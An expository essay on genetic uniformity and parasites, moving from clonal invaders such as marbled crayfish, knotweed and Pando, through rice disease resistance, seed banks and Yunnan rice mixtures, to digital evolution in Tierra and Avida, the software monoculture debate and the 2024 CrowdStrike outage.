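Biologists at first expected cold winters to keep marbled crayfish from settling in temperate Europe, because every record there was of a single animal. In 2010 researchers found them throughout a German lake, at least as dense there as a successful invader from temperate North America. Van Mierlo and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers kept 50 animals outdoors in water below 10 °C for five months. Sixty per cent of the large animals survived, compared with 8 per cent of the small ones. All the survivors began to reproduce within weeks of returning to warm water. Wild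 marbled crayfish live at temperatures from 0 to 38 °C, and in both acidic and slightly alkaline water.

Marbled crayfish do have limits. In water about a sixth as salty as the sea, they grew poorly and did not reproduce. *Life History Responses of Four Invasive Crayfish Species Under Prolonged Suboptimal Temperatures* reports on crayfish kept in laboratory tanks at about 16 °C for 45 weeks. Marbled crayfish outgrew and outlived spiny-cheek crayfish, but the larger, more aggressive red swamp crayfish consistently held them back.

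The founding female may have had a general-purpose genotype, one that does tolerably well in a wide range of conditions. Her descendants may also use the same genes differently in different places. Cells attach chemical tags called methyl groups to their DNA, and the pattern of tags can affect how active genes are without changing the genetic sequence. Van Mierlo and colleagues cite one study that found distinctive tag patterns in crayfish from each of four sites, and another in which the patterns changed within a month of the crayfish being moved.

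Diaz-Larrosa and colleagues looked for the effects of such changes by studying Dnmt1, an enzyme that maintains the tags. After a day at 4 °C, its gene was about half as active as usual in the crayfish's blood cells, and after a day of recovery it was less than a tenth as active. The researchers then suppressed the gene by injection and put the animals in a maze. Treated crayfish spent 47 per cent less time motionless than untreated ones and made twice as many attempts to climb, which biologists associate with successful invaders. The treated animals also had twice as many mature immune cells.

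The maze test used only 17 animals and did not show that the change helps crayfish survive or breed in a lake. A tolerant genotype, large clutches and human transport might be enough to explain the invasion.

### Crayfish plague

North American crayfish brought crayfish plague to Europe, where it has killed large numbers of native crayfish. Its cause is *Aphanomyces astaci*, an oomycete like the potato blight. *Dataset of the de novo assembly and annotation of the marbled crayfish* describes an infection experiment in which marbled crayfish, though genetically uniform, strongly resisted two strains, one of them lethal to the noble crayfish, a native European species. Researchers also found the pathogen in one captive population of marbled crayfish and two of three wild ones, but saw no obvious deaths from it. *Ecological plasticity and commercial impact of invasive marbled crayfish populations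 in Madagascar* reports that 96 of 100 animals there had no detectable infection or only a very low level.

The marbled crayfish probably inherited its resistance to crayfish plague from its North American ancestors, which had long lived with the pathogen. Every copy has the same protection, just as every Cavendish banana resists the strains that killed Gros Michel. Marbled crayfish can still carry the plague to other crayfish, which is a concern in Madagascar because seven crayfish species live only there.

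The Madagascar study contrasts the clone's success with the Red Queen hypothesis, under which it should struggle. But the hypothesis predicts trouble only once parasites have adapted to a common genotype. Marbled crayfish live only outside the native range of their parent species, the slough crayfish, so they have not faced all the parasites that evolved with it.

### Mud snails and knotweed abroad

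Biologists know more about the enemies that the New Zealand mud snail left behind, because they have studied the worms that sterilise its common clones in New Zealand. The snail now lives on six continents, and *Population influences desiccation tolerance in an invasive aquatic snail, Potamopyrgus antipodarum* reports that it tolerates temperatures from near freezing to 34 °C. According to *Invasive freshwater snails form novel microbial relationships*, the invading lineages in Europe and North America are asexual and vary less than the snails in New Zealand. *Adaptive responses and invasion* reports that one clone, US 1, has spread rapidly through the western United States since 1987.

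The Red Queen hypothesis would predict this, since a common clone can keep its lead when its native parasitic worms are absent. However, US 1 also left the sexual snails behind, so it has never competed with them in America. Its dominance may be partly due to how few kinds of snail arrived. The snail's flexibility probably also helped. *Bringing Disciplines and People Together to Characterize the Plastic and Genetic Responses* cites evidence that genetic differences contributed little to how the snails adjusted to different water speeds.

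Japanese knotweed, *Reynoutria japonica*, reached Europe in the mid-nineteenth century. *New insights into the phylogenetic relationships of Japanese knotweed* reports that the main form there is a single female clone. It produces seed only by crossing with related plants, and otherwise spreads from pieces of its underground stems. British law treats soil containing knotweed as controlled waste. According to *Japanese knotweed (Fallopia japonica)*, this can make building projects much more expensive.

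*Regional differences in clonal Japanese knotweed* reports that infrared measurements could distinguish plants from different parts of Britain by their chemistry, probably because one genotype develops differently in different conditions. *General‐purpose genotypes and evolution of higher plasticity in clonality underlie knotweed invasion* compares plants from 55 native and 73 introduced populations, grown in two gardens in China. It attributes the invasion to general-purpose genotypes and the evolution of more flexible clonal growth.

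The British study also cites a count in which 70 per cent of 468 invasive plant species were clonal. This is good evidence that cloning helps a plant invade, but weaker evidence about genetic uniformity, because "clonal" in such counts means that a plant can spread without seed. Many of these plants also produce seed, so their populations can be genetically varied.

### Pando

Pando, a clone of quaking aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 stems spread over 43 hectares. Its stems live for about a century, but new ones grow from the roots, and the clone may be more than ten thousand years old. *“Pando” Lives* (2008) confirmed its extent by comparing DNA from 209 stems, and found another 40 genotypes growing beside it.

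*Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth's largest organisms, Pando* estimates Pando's age from mutations that arose as the clone grew. The researchers sequenced more than 500 samples from Pando and neighbouring clones. They discarded variants also found in other aspens, since these were probably present in the seed that founded Pando, and identified 3,942 apparent new mutations in 89 Pando samples. They converted the differences between samples into years using a mutation rate measured in another tree species. The estimates ranged from about 12,000 to 37,000 years, depending mainly on how many of the apparent mutations were real and how many real ones the team had missed.

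The uncertainty may be greater than this range suggests. The team sequenced 12 samples repeatedly and found that the original sequencing had detected only about a fifth of the mutations that the repeats revealed. Neighbouring stems should share more mutations than distant ones, but across the whole stand the difference was tiny. The researchers suggest that roots may spread fast enough to mix the lineages, or that many mutations never pass into new stems. One of the paper's referees thinks the weak pattern means that many of the mutations are sequencing errors, and warns that a higher mutation rate would make the clone considerably younger. According to Utah State University's *Sizing Up Pando*, there is no good method for dating the clone. Nearby lake sediments contain poplar or aspen pollen from the past 15,000 years, which shows that such trees could grow there but not that Pando did.

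Aspen clones do lose male fertility as they age, according to *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree* (Ally, Ritland and Otto, 2010), which estimated the clones' ages from their DNA. A clone that spreads through its roots doesn't immediately need pollen, so selection may do little to remove mutations that damage pollen.

Pando lives in its species' native range, so it did not last by moving away from its enemies. It is also a small target compared with United Fruit's banana plantations. Its most obvious threat today is deer and cattle, which eat the young stems before they mature and would endanger a mixed forest too. New Atlas reports that the ecologist Paul Rogers has warned that Pando could break into three separate stands.

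### What newcomers leave behind

Enemy release, the advantage of reaching a place without one's usual enemies, could explain why the crayfish, the snail and the knotweed have done so well. Mark Torchin and colleagues tested this in 2003 by comparing the parasites of 26 animal species in their native and introduced ranges. According to *Parasites as Drivers and Passengers of Human-Mediated Biological Invasions*, they found that introduced populations generally had fewer kinds of parasite and a smaller share of infected animals. On average, a species had 16 parasites in its native range. Only about three of these travelled with it, and it picked up about four new ones. In the same year, Charles Mitchell and Alison Power studied 473 European plant species that had spread to the United States. On average, each had 84 per cent fewer fungi and 24 per cent fewer viruses there than in Europe.

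Later studies mostly agree. *Evidence for the Vacated Niche Hypothesis in Parasites of Invasive Mammals* reports fewer parasite species in the invaded range, even counting newly acquired ones, but cautions that biologists may have missed some and that the number of species does not show how much harm they do. *Diversity, Loss, and Gain of Malaria Parasites in a Globally Invasive Bird* describes tests on 1,820 house sparrows from six continents. In the Americas, the birds had lost their native malaria-like parasites and acquired local ones, but fewer birds were infected.

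Introduced species do not always escape their parasites, however. *Gyrodactylus spp. diversity in native and introduced minnow (Phoxinus phoxinus) populations* found that introduced minnows had about as many species of one group of parasites as native minnows. The paper suggests that parasites that need only one kind of host are more likely to survive a move than those that need several.

Most of these species reproduce sexually, so enemy release helps genetically varied newcomers as well as uniform ones. It may matter more to a clone, because a clone is less likely to include members that can resist an old enemy if one arrives.

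### When enemies catch up

Rusty crayfish became established in Trout Lake, Wisconsin, in the 1980s and multiplied. By 2019 a single-celled parasite had infected 48 per cent of them, according to the Invasive Crayfish Collaborative's *ICC Lightning Talks Session 1* (2026), and the population collapsed. Reisinger, Stratton and colleagues (2026), in *Pathogen accumulation and the collapse of the invasive rusty crayfish population*, found that the parasite reduced the crayfish's survival and fertility and was more common where they were crowded. The team found no sign of the parasite in a native crayfish, which became more abundant.

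Rusty crayfish reproduce sexually, so a population can lose its freedom from natural enemies even if it is not genetically uniform. The parasite took more than three decades to become this common, and marbled crayfish have lived in the wild for little more than two decades. Dense populations of an invader also make it easier for a new parasite to spread.

Biologists have tried to speed up this process for knotweed. In 2010 the British government approved the release of *Aphalara itadori*, a small Japanese insect that sucks the plant's sap. The clone's uniformity should have helped, since an insect that does well on one plant should do well on nearly all of them. Some of the insects survived the winter, but they coped badly with local conditions and did not become numerous enough to control the knotweed.

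### The clones nobody counted

People notice the clones that spread. Van Mierlo and colleagues think triploid crayfish that reproduce without males could arise in nature. If some hatched in Florida and soon died out among the parasites and competitors their parents lived with, there would probably be no record of them.

Most thriving clones are also young. If a clone had a 2 per cent chance each year of meeting an enemy that destroys it, 55 per cent of such clones would still be thriving after 30 years. After 175 years, roughly the time knotweed has been in Europe, only about 3 per cent would be. The marbled crayfish's two decades of success in Madagascar therefore do not rule out a serious long-term risk.

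Knotweed's longer record is less reassuring than it seems, because biologists chose the plant as an example for having lasted. If a thousand clones had arrived with it and faced the same 2 per cent risk, about thirty would still be spreading today, and people would study those.

If clonal newcomers died out early, that would not prove that uniformity was to blame, since a cold winter or a lack of food can also wipe out a new population. A fair test would follow clonal and sexual newcomers from arrival and compare how many of each survived. It would have to run for decades, because a single clonal animal or plant can found a population, and that early advantage could hide a later weakness to parasites.

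## Rice, wild relatives and seed banks

Marbled crayfish may thrive partly because people carried them away from their native parasites. Staple crops seldom escape their pests and diseases for long, so when a disease spreads, farmers depend on breeders to find resistant plants. Sometimes breeders can find resistance only in a crop wild relative, a wild species related closely enough to the crop that its genes can be bred into it. Rice breeders faced this problem around 1970, when grassy stunt virus was ruining harvests in parts of South and Southeast Asia.

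Researchers first reported grassy stunt in the Philippines in 1963. The brown planthopper, an insect that feeds on rice, carries the virus from plant to plant. Infected plants stay short and put out many narrow leaves, and those infected as seedlings produce little or no grain. According to Cabauatan, Cabunagan and Choi's *Rice viruses transmitted by the brown planthopper Nilaparvata lugens Stål*, the disease was common in Indonesia from 1970 to 1977 and in India from 1972 to 1984.

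### One sample in several thousand

The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), in the Philippines, had bred some of the first high-yielding rice varieties and kept a large collection of seed. *Interspecific Hybridization Is an Important Driving Force for Origin and Diversification* reports that researchers screened 6,723 samples of cultivated rice and several wild species for resistance to the virus. The only resistant sample was a wild rice, *Oryza nivara*, from Uttar Pradesh in northern India. If IRRI had held only a random half of those samples, it would have had an even chance of missing the resistant one.

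The resistance came from a single dominant gene, so a plant needed only one copy. IRRI's booklet *IR36* dates the discovery to 1969 and describes how breeders crossed the wild rice with IR24, a variety with good grain, and then crossed the offspring back to IR24 three times. The repeated crosses diluted the wild plant's other genes until, on average, only about 6 per cent of the final plants' genes came from *O. nivara*.

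In 1971 the breeders crossed one of these plants with a line that resisted bacterial blight and planthoppers, then crossed the offspring with an Indian line that resisted other pests. They grew the next generation without insecticide in a part of Luzon where disease and insects were common, and harvested 937 plants that had stayed healthy. They planted the offspring in a field full of planthoppers, which killed the susceptible plants. After further trials, the Philippine Seed Board named one surviving line IR36 in May 1976. According to Barclay's *Feral play*, IRRI had released three other varieties with the wild gene two years earlier.

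By the early 1980s farmers were growing IR36 on almost 11 million hectares, which IRRI said was more than any other variety of any food crop had ever covered. It covered up to 90 per cent of the rice land in East Java and Bali. A gene from one wild population had helped make this spread possible. IR36 had 13 parents from six countries, but rice mostly fertilises itself, so the plants of a finished variety are nearly identical. Gurdev Khush, who led the breeding team, stressed that new varieties needed a broader genetic base, and IRRI released replacements that took their resistance from other sources.

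### Without the wild rice

Khush told Barclay that nobody has ever found that population of *O. nivara* again. If collectors had not taken seed from it, the gene might have disappeared before anyone knew it existed.

Without the wild gene, the consequences for Asian farmers would probably have been serious but local. Cabauatan and colleagues put the average loss from all insect-borne rice viruses at less than 1.5 per cent of the crop worldwide, though an epidemic can destroy every plant in a field. Breeders could also have fought grassy stunt by making rice resistant to the planthopper. These varieties had little grassy stunt at first, but new types of planthopper overcame their resistance within a few years. The Philippines and Indonesia would therefore probably have had more bad years and used more insecticide without the gene.

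Economists estimated that IR36 added 5 million tonnes to Asia's annual rice harvest. The wild gene accounts for only part of that gain, because IR36 also ripened early, yielded well and resisted several other pests.

Breeders might also have found another source of resistance later. Some kinds of resistance are much more common in wild rice. *A genome-wide association study in Indian wild rice accessions* reports that 40 of 270 wild samples strongly resisted a worm that attacks rice roots. It also cites an estimate that modern rice varieties keep only 20 per cent of the genetic diversity of their wild relatives.

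### Seeds in cold storage

The Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov built the first great seed collection of this kind. In the 1920s and 1930s he led expeditions to the regions where he thought people had first domesticated each crop, because he expected to find the most diversity there. By 1940 his institute in Leningrad held about 250,000 samples. The Soviet police arrested him that year, and he died in prison in 1943. During the German siege of the city, several of his staff starved to death while guarding edible seeds.

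A gene bank is a collection of seeds or living plant tissue kept as a reserve of genetic diversity. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) counted nearly six million samples in more than 850 gene banks in its latest world report on crop diversity, published in 2025. Most hold seed, which staff dry and store at about −18 °C. Gene banks keep seedless bananas as small plants in test tubes or as tissue frozen in liquid nitrogen. IRRI now holds more than 132,000 samples, up from 30,000 in its early years, according to *IRGC 101979*, a page of its online catalogue.

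A single building can burn or flood, so gene banks send duplicates elsewhere. In 1985 IRRI sent a copy of the resistant *O. nivara* to the NPGS, the national plant collection of the United States. The largest store of duplicates is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which the Norwegian government opened in 2008 inside a mountain on an Arctic island. The vault held 1,401,285 samples in June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) reports that gene banks added more than 16,000 in October, including 773 in Ukraine's first deposit since the war began in 2022. Masud's *Inside Svalbard* (2026) puts the vault's share of the world's unique crop samples at 40 to 50 per cent.

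Depositors at the Svalbard seed vault keep ownership of their seed and can take it back. ICARDA, a research centre for dry-land farming that had its headquarters and gene bank near Aleppo in Syria, was the first to do so. It had sent copies of most of its collection to Svalbard before the civil war forced its staff out. In 2015 it withdrew about 38,000 samples, planted them in Lebanon and Morocco, and grew enough seed to rebuild its working collection. It began returning fresh copies to Svalbard in 2017 and made further withdrawals that year and in 2019. In June 2026 it deposited another 1,172 samples, including 302 of chickpea.

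The Aleppo collection survived because someone had copied it in time. Sudan's gene bank has also been sending seed during a civil war, including 982 samples in June 2026, almost half of them pearl millet.

### Ageing seeds and missing species

Cold storage slows the ageing of seeds but doesn't stop it, so gene banks germinate a few seeds from each sample every few years. Under international standards, they should regenerate a sample, by planting it and harvesting new seed, when germination falls below 85 per cent of its original level.

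Seed banks can lose some of the diversity they exist to keep when they regenerate their samples. If one plant in twenty in a sample carries a rare resistance gene and the staff grow 30 plants to renew it, the chance that none of the 30 carries the gene is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. Growing 100 plants cuts the chance to 0.6 per cent but takes more than three times as much land. The seed that survives storage best, or grows best in the gene bank's fields, may also come to dominate the sample.

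Norway stores the duplicates free of charge, but the depositing gene banks still have to pay to regenerate their seed. FAO's report describes shortages of money and trained staff. In February 2025 the US government dismissed some of the staff who look after its national plant collections, though some soon returned after a legal challenge. The Crop Trust, an international organisation, gives important gene banks steady funding from an endowment. Burkina Faso and Niger made their first deposits in Svalbard in June 2026 with help from a fund under the international treaty on crop diversity.

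Wild relatives are the weakest part of the reserve. In 2016 Nora Castañeda-Álvarez and colleagues published a survey of 1,076 wild relatives of 81 crops. They found that gene banks had no samples of 29 per cent of these plants and fewer than ten of another 24 per cent. Even a species with ten samples may be poorly covered, since only one of IRRI's samples resisted grassy stunt.

### Rows of sticky rice in Yunnan

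Seed in a freezer cannot slow an epidemic in the field, because spores land on whatever farmers have planted. The best-known field test of crop diversity took place in Yunnan, in south-west China, where the main rice disease is blast, a fungal disease. Farmers there grow glutinous (sticky) rice, which is valuable but very susceptible to blast, and hybrid rice, which mostly resists it.

In 1997, Youyong Zhu of Yunnan Agricultural University and colleagues at IRRI and elsewhere began by planting different rice varieties in neighbouring plots of about a fifteenth of a hectare each, but the susceptible varieties still became badly diseased. In another part of the same county, farmers instead planted a single row of sticky rice between every four rows of hybrid rice, as some of them had done since about 1983, and the blast almost disappeared. The team describes both trials in *Exploiting Biodiversity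 for Sustainable Pest Management* (2001), edited by Mew, Borromeo and Hardy. The failed design had the same weakness as the ten genotypes planted in separate blocks.

In 1998 farmers planted the alternating rows in every rice field in five townships, 812 hectares in all. The next year they extended the method to 3,342 hectares in ten townships. The researchers also grew small plots of the mixture beside plots of each variety alone, at 15 sites in 1998 and 30 in 1999.

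Zhu's team reported in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (2000) that blast was 94 per cent less severe on the susceptible varieties in mixtures than in monoculture, and that these varieties yielded 89 per cent more. The yield increase applies only to the susceptible sticky rice, which filled one row in five. The farmers added it to hybrid rice planted at the usual density, and most fields gained 0.8 to 0.9 tonnes per hectare over hybrid rice alone. In the second year the farmers needed no fungicide sprays on the leaves.

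Dilution alone would probably not have achieved this. Suppose a strain of blast can infect only the sticky rice, and each infected plant in a pure stand would infect six others. If one plant in five is susceptible, each case still causes 1.2 new infections, and the outbreak grows. The resistant rows probably also helped by blocking spores, and plants may defend themselves better after contact with a strain that cannot infect them.

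The mixed fields were also drier. Blast spores need wet leaves to infect, and the sticky rice stood 35 to 40 centimetres taller than the hybrid, so air could move around its grain heads. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2005) measured humidity at the height of the grain heads at eight each morning. Over two seasons the air was saturated on an average of 20 days in pure stands of sticky rice and 2.2 days in mixtures. Dew covered 84 per cent of the leaf area in pure stands and 36 per cent in mixtures. Much of the benefit therefore came from mixing tall plants with short ones, and a mixture of equally tall varieties might do less well.

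The hybrid rice benefited less from mixing. Its blast was only 1 to 25 per cent less severe in mixtures in 1998, though it averaged 59 per cent less severe in 1999. The researchers may have underestimated all these effects, because spores could drift from their monoculture plots into the mixed plots beside them.

Farmers adopted the method quickly. The area planted this way grew from 43,000 hectares in 2000 to more than 200,000 in 2002, according to the blog post *Feet of clay* (2007), which argues that only success can explain such growth. A government campaign also helped, with short films on local television and training for more than 7,000 farmers in 2000 alone. According to Rice Today, IRRI's magazine, farmers also began planting 26 traditional varieties between the hybrid rows. Many of these had fallen out of use because of blast, so mixing brought some diversity back into the fields.

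Mixtures do not always work so well. Pélissier, Ballini and colleagues (2023), in *The genetic identity of neighboring plants in intraspecific mixtures modulates disease susceptibility*, call the effect of mixtures on pests highly variable and often unpredictable. In both rice and wheat, the genetic identity of a plant's neighbour can change how susceptible the plant is to disease. Harvesting is another obstacle. Yunnan's farmers cut rice by hand and can easily keep the two kinds apart, but a combine harvester would mix them. According to PANNA, a group that campaigns against pesticides, some farmers in the north-western United States avoid the problem by mixing wheat varieties they can sell together.

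Most of the plants in a Yunnan mixture belong to one hybrid variety. If a strain of blast overcame the hybrid's resistance, the sticky rice would lose its protection as well. Zhu's team recognised this danger and screened 208 varieties for other combinations before the fungus could adapt.

### When the virus changed

Breeders needed five years to get from the resistant wild rice to the first varieties, and seven to get to IR36, even though the gene was dominant and rice can produce more than one generation a year. American seed companies recovered faster from the 1970 blight only because they already had usable lines with normal cytoplasm. Gene banks seldom hold anything so close to a finished crop. Their wild samples may shed their seed before harvest or taste bad, and breeders need many generations to remove such traits.

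Someone also has to find the useful gene. The NPGS record for the *O. nivara* sample includes the note "Resistant to grassy stunt", but many stored samples have no such information. Breeders can test seed only against diseases they have already encountered. Nobody in 1960 could have searched a gene bank for corn that resisted race T, because American scientists did not yet know of it.

Stored seed, like an archived AI model, stays the same while its enemies change. Some years after the first varieties with the wild resistance gene appeared, plants carrying it began to turn yellow and die in the Philippines. Hibino, Cabauatan and colleagues (1985), in *Rice Grassy Stunt Virus Strain Causing Tungrolike Symptoms in the Philippines*, identified the cause as a new strain of grassy stunt and found that varieties resistant to the old strain were susceptible to the new one.

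The wild rice could provide no further protection. *Brown Planthopper Resurgence on IR36 in Mindanao Philippines* reports that the old virus had infected 2 of 105 *O. nivara* plants, but the new one infected 52 of 56. The gene had worked for about eight years, roughly as long as some of the wild potato genes that late blight overcame. Gray, Mahama and Suza report in *Rice 'IR36'* that the planthopper also adapted to IR36. In 2005 and 2006, grassy stunt and a second virus damaged more than 485,000 hectares in southern Vietnam and destroyed 828,000 tonnes of rice. The grassy stunt there seemed to differ from earlier samples, and Cabauatan and colleagues note that resistance to a virus often works only against some strains.

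Old genotypes can sometimes become useful again, because parasites may lose the ability to infect a genotype that has become rare. The bacteria in the Belgian pond seem to have done so to a modest degree. A variety that farmers abandoned decades ago may therefore resist some of today's diseases, though breeders have to test it to find out.

On the Yuanyang terraces in Yunnan, farmers still grow almost 200 kinds of rice, according to INRAE's *Genetic diversity*. Because the farmers resow their own seed, these varieties can keep evolving with blast. Gladieux, van Oosterhout and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive immune receptor repertoire diversity in disease-resistant rice landraces*, found that the terrace varieties carry many different versions of the genes that detect infections, and that some of this diversity is very old. The team thinks this diversity may explain why traditional farms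 have less disease. The genetic evidence can't establish that, because the terraces also differ from modern rice fields in other ways, such as how much fertiliser farmers use, and heavy nitrogen use makes blast worse.

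## Copied programs: the software monoculture dispute and tests on AI models

Rice can keep changing as farmers resow it, but a computer program stays the same when copied unless there is an error. The biologist Thomas Ray tested whether programs would evolve if a computer made occasional copying errors. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he reports that the programs evolved and that some became parasites.

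### Parasites in Tierra

Ray built a simulated computer called Tierra, with memory for 60,000 instructions. He put in one program, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long and only copied itself into free memory, as did each of its copies. When the memory was about 80 per cent full, Tierra began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Ray set Tierra to change one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 3 and 8 per cent of the ancestor's copies contained an error. He notes that there would have been no evolution without such errors.

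Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions that Tierra carried out. In one case, a single changed bit made a program measure its length wrongly, as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the copying code. These short programs could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run each other's instructions, so they used the copying code of full-length neighbours. The parasites did not harm these hosts directly, but they competed with them for memory and had the advantage of being shorter. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had none within reach and died out, and the hosts recovered.

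Some 79-instruction programs could resist this parasite, until its 51-instruction descendant got past their resistance. Other programs exploited the parasites, because a parasite that ran their copying instructions copied them instead of itself. These programs drove the parasites extinct. The survivors were closely related, and programs that could reproduce only beside others like themselves took over. A 27-instruction cheat then invaded them by placing itself between two neighbours.

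Ray also tested whether parasites preserve diversity. He turned mutation off and started a community with hosts of 20 different lengths. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest kinds remained. When he repeated this with one kind of parasite added, 16 kinds remained, 15 of them hosts. He describes only one run of each, so chance may account for part of the difference.

### Parasites that evolve in Avida

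*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) reports a larger experiment in a later system called Avida. Host programs obtained the resources they needed to reproduce by performing any of nine logical operations on binary numbers. The simplest operation takes one basic step and the hardest takes at least five, but the harder ones earned no extra reward. A parasite could infect a host if they shared at least one operation, and it then took 80 per cent of the host's processing time. A parasite that performed several operations could therefore infect several kinds of host, whereas each parasite in the matching model of the snails and their worms can infect only one host genotype.

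The team ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, all starting from a host that could perform only one of the simplest operations. The hardest operation evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of the others. Hosts could escape infection by switching to an operation that few parasites performed. Parasites often kept four or five operations, including some that hosts had abandoned. Going back to an old operation therefore gave hosts little protection, and they had to find new and usually harder ones.

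Parasites also preserved old lineages. In runs without them, the most recent common ancestor of all the surviving hosts typically arose about 70 per cent of the way through, because one lineage after another had replaced all its competitors. In runs where parasites survived, that ancestor typically arose only 3 per cent of the way through, so lineages that separated early were still there at the end. Negative frequency-dependent selection should produce this pattern because it protects rare types.

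The researchers then tested whether the parasites had to respond to the hosts. In one set of runs, they froze the mix of parasites from halfway through an earlier run. In another, they replayed the parasite changes from that earlier run, regardless of what the new hosts did. Hosts in both sets became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could adapt to them. Similarly, Morran's roundworms mated more often in the long run only when their bacteria could evolve.

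Tierra and Avida show that parasites don't require biology, but both depended on hosts that changed when they reproduced. Avida's first hosts averaged one mutation in every four copies. Copying ordinary software produces no new types. Attackers keep finding new methods while every copy of a program stays the same until its makers release an update.

### The dispute over Windows

A worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that worms did so much damage because most computers ran the same operating system, Microsoft's Windows. They cited estimates that Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002 and more than 97 per cent of the wider market.

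Geer and colleagues argued that an attack on a computer exploits a flaw already in its software. If nearly all computers run the same software, they have the same flaws, so a worm that exploits one of those flaws can infect most of the computers it reaches. Each infected computer can then attack others. Geer and colleagues called this cascade failure, and gave the worms Nimda and Slammer as examples. Spare computers protect an organisation against random faults such as a broken disk, but not against a worm that can infect the spares too. They thought the only protection was to use more than one kind of system, as farmers plant more than one crop.

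They also accused Microsoft of tying its programs together so tightly that customers could not easily replace one of them. According to Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, Geer wanted Microsoft to publish the technical specifications that competitors would need to write alternatives. Geer worked for @Stake, a consulting company that did business with Microsoft. He told eWeek, in *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*, that he had lost his job because of the report.

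In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Geer compared the defenders of uniform systems to the Red Queen. He argued that a farm monoculture needs more and more fertiliser, pesticide and surveillance, and that a computer monoculture likewise needs more and more work from the people who maintain it. Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft replied that diversity has drawbacks too, since a company that writes its own programs would have to rewrite them for each system. He pointed out that airlines prefer to standardise their aircraft, even though one design defect could then ground the whole fleet. Aucsmith also thought that computers already varied where it mattered, in defences such as firewalls and antivirus software.

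On a mailing list, the security specialist Marcus Ranum (2005) called the whole concept of a software monoculture "ridiculous" and said that administration costs rise steeply as systems become more varied.

### Schneier's three objections

Schneier and Ranum returned to the subject in 2010. Schneier, in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, still thought that monocultures were dangerous, but he now saw three flaws in the analysis he had signed. (He also repeated the story that the Irish planted only one variety of potato, which Ó Gráda's evidence contradicts.)

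One flaw in the monoculture argument was that it treated computers as if they were all alike, like potatoes of one variety. Two computers with the same operating system may have different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and updates. Schneier estimated that the Storm worm infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about one per cent.

Schneier also thought the earlier analysis had understated the cost of diversity. A company that runs half its computers on Windows and half on Linux needs staff who understand both. If it can afford only mediocre administrators for each, it may be less safe than a company whose experts have secured a single system.

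His remaining objection was that companies can't get much diversity. Traditional South American farmers grow hundreds of varieties of potato, but a company can realistically choose from only two or three operating systems. The mixed-field formula supports him. If each infected computer would infect six others in a uniform network, two equally common systems reduce that to three, and the worm still spreads. A worm can also try thousands of addresses, so even dozens of systems might not stop it. An intruder who needs to get into only one computer can also pick whichever system is weaker.

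A second operating system can be useful for more than stopping an epidemic. A worm that can infect only Windows leaves the Linux half of a network working. That would help a hospital that must keep some computers running, but a company that stores the same secret on every computer might be worse off with two systems, because a break-in to either would reveal it.

The 2003 argument also confused uniformity with poor quality. Securosis, a security research firm, observed in 2010 that much of the argument had been about Microsoft's culture of insecurity, and that the company had since greatly improved its products. Uniformity is less dangerous when the shared system has few flaws.

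### Making each copy a little different

The US Air Force faced this choice when it decided to put almost identical software on all its desktop computers. In October 2007 two Cornell computer scientists, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, held a workshop for the Air Force on the risks. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008), recommends going ahead with the plan because it finds that uniformity helps against some attacks and makes others worse.

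Many attacks exploit mistakes in a computer's configuration. A monoculture reduces these mistakes because experts can prepare one configuration carefully and use it everywhere. Other attacks exploit errors in the software itself, and a monoculture makes them more dangerous because every copy has the same errors. Others exploit one computer's trust in another. Diversity can make these attacks worse because a more varied network is more likely to contain at least one weak machine that the others trust.

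Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, judged that a sensible defence against attacks on errors in the software was to keep the same program but vary each copy automatically. For example, a computer can place the parts of a program at random positions in its memory each time it starts. Users notice no change, but an attack that relies on finding something at a particular position will usually fail. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft announced this kind of variation for Windows Vista in March 2006, and that Geer felt "total vindication".

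Varying how copies of a program are arranged in memory can make it much harder for a worm to spread. If there are 256 equally common arrangements and a worm works against only one, each infected computer would have to reach more than 256 others for the worm to keep spreading. Plant breeders can do something similar only with great effort, as Browning's group did with its oat mixtures.

Automatic variation has limits. When an attack fails because it was written for a different arrangement, the program usually crashes. The attacker gets no data, but the user loses the service, which may be unacceptable in a military operation. An attack can also succeed by chance, and attackers may be able to work out the arrangement from information that a crash leaves behind. Above all, rearranging a program does not change what it does, so an error in its logic remains in every copy, just as Texas cytoplasm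 remained in hundreds of different corn hybrids.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 a fault in one shared program stopped millions of computers at once, with no attacker involved. The security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running its protective software. The software tried to read one more item of data than it had received, which crashed Windows. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the affected computers by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

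Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had failed. These were less than one per cent of those running Windows, but they included many of the machines that airlines, banks and hospitals depended on. An average over all computers can therefore hide a monoculture among the important ones.

Every affected computer received the faulty update directly from CrowdStrike, whereas a worm or a fungus spreads from one host to another. There was therefore no threshold below which the outbreak would have died out, and the damage depended on how many machines used the software. Randomizing where programs sit in memory would not have helped, because every copy made the same mistake with the same data. Apple and Linux computers did not receive the update and kept working.

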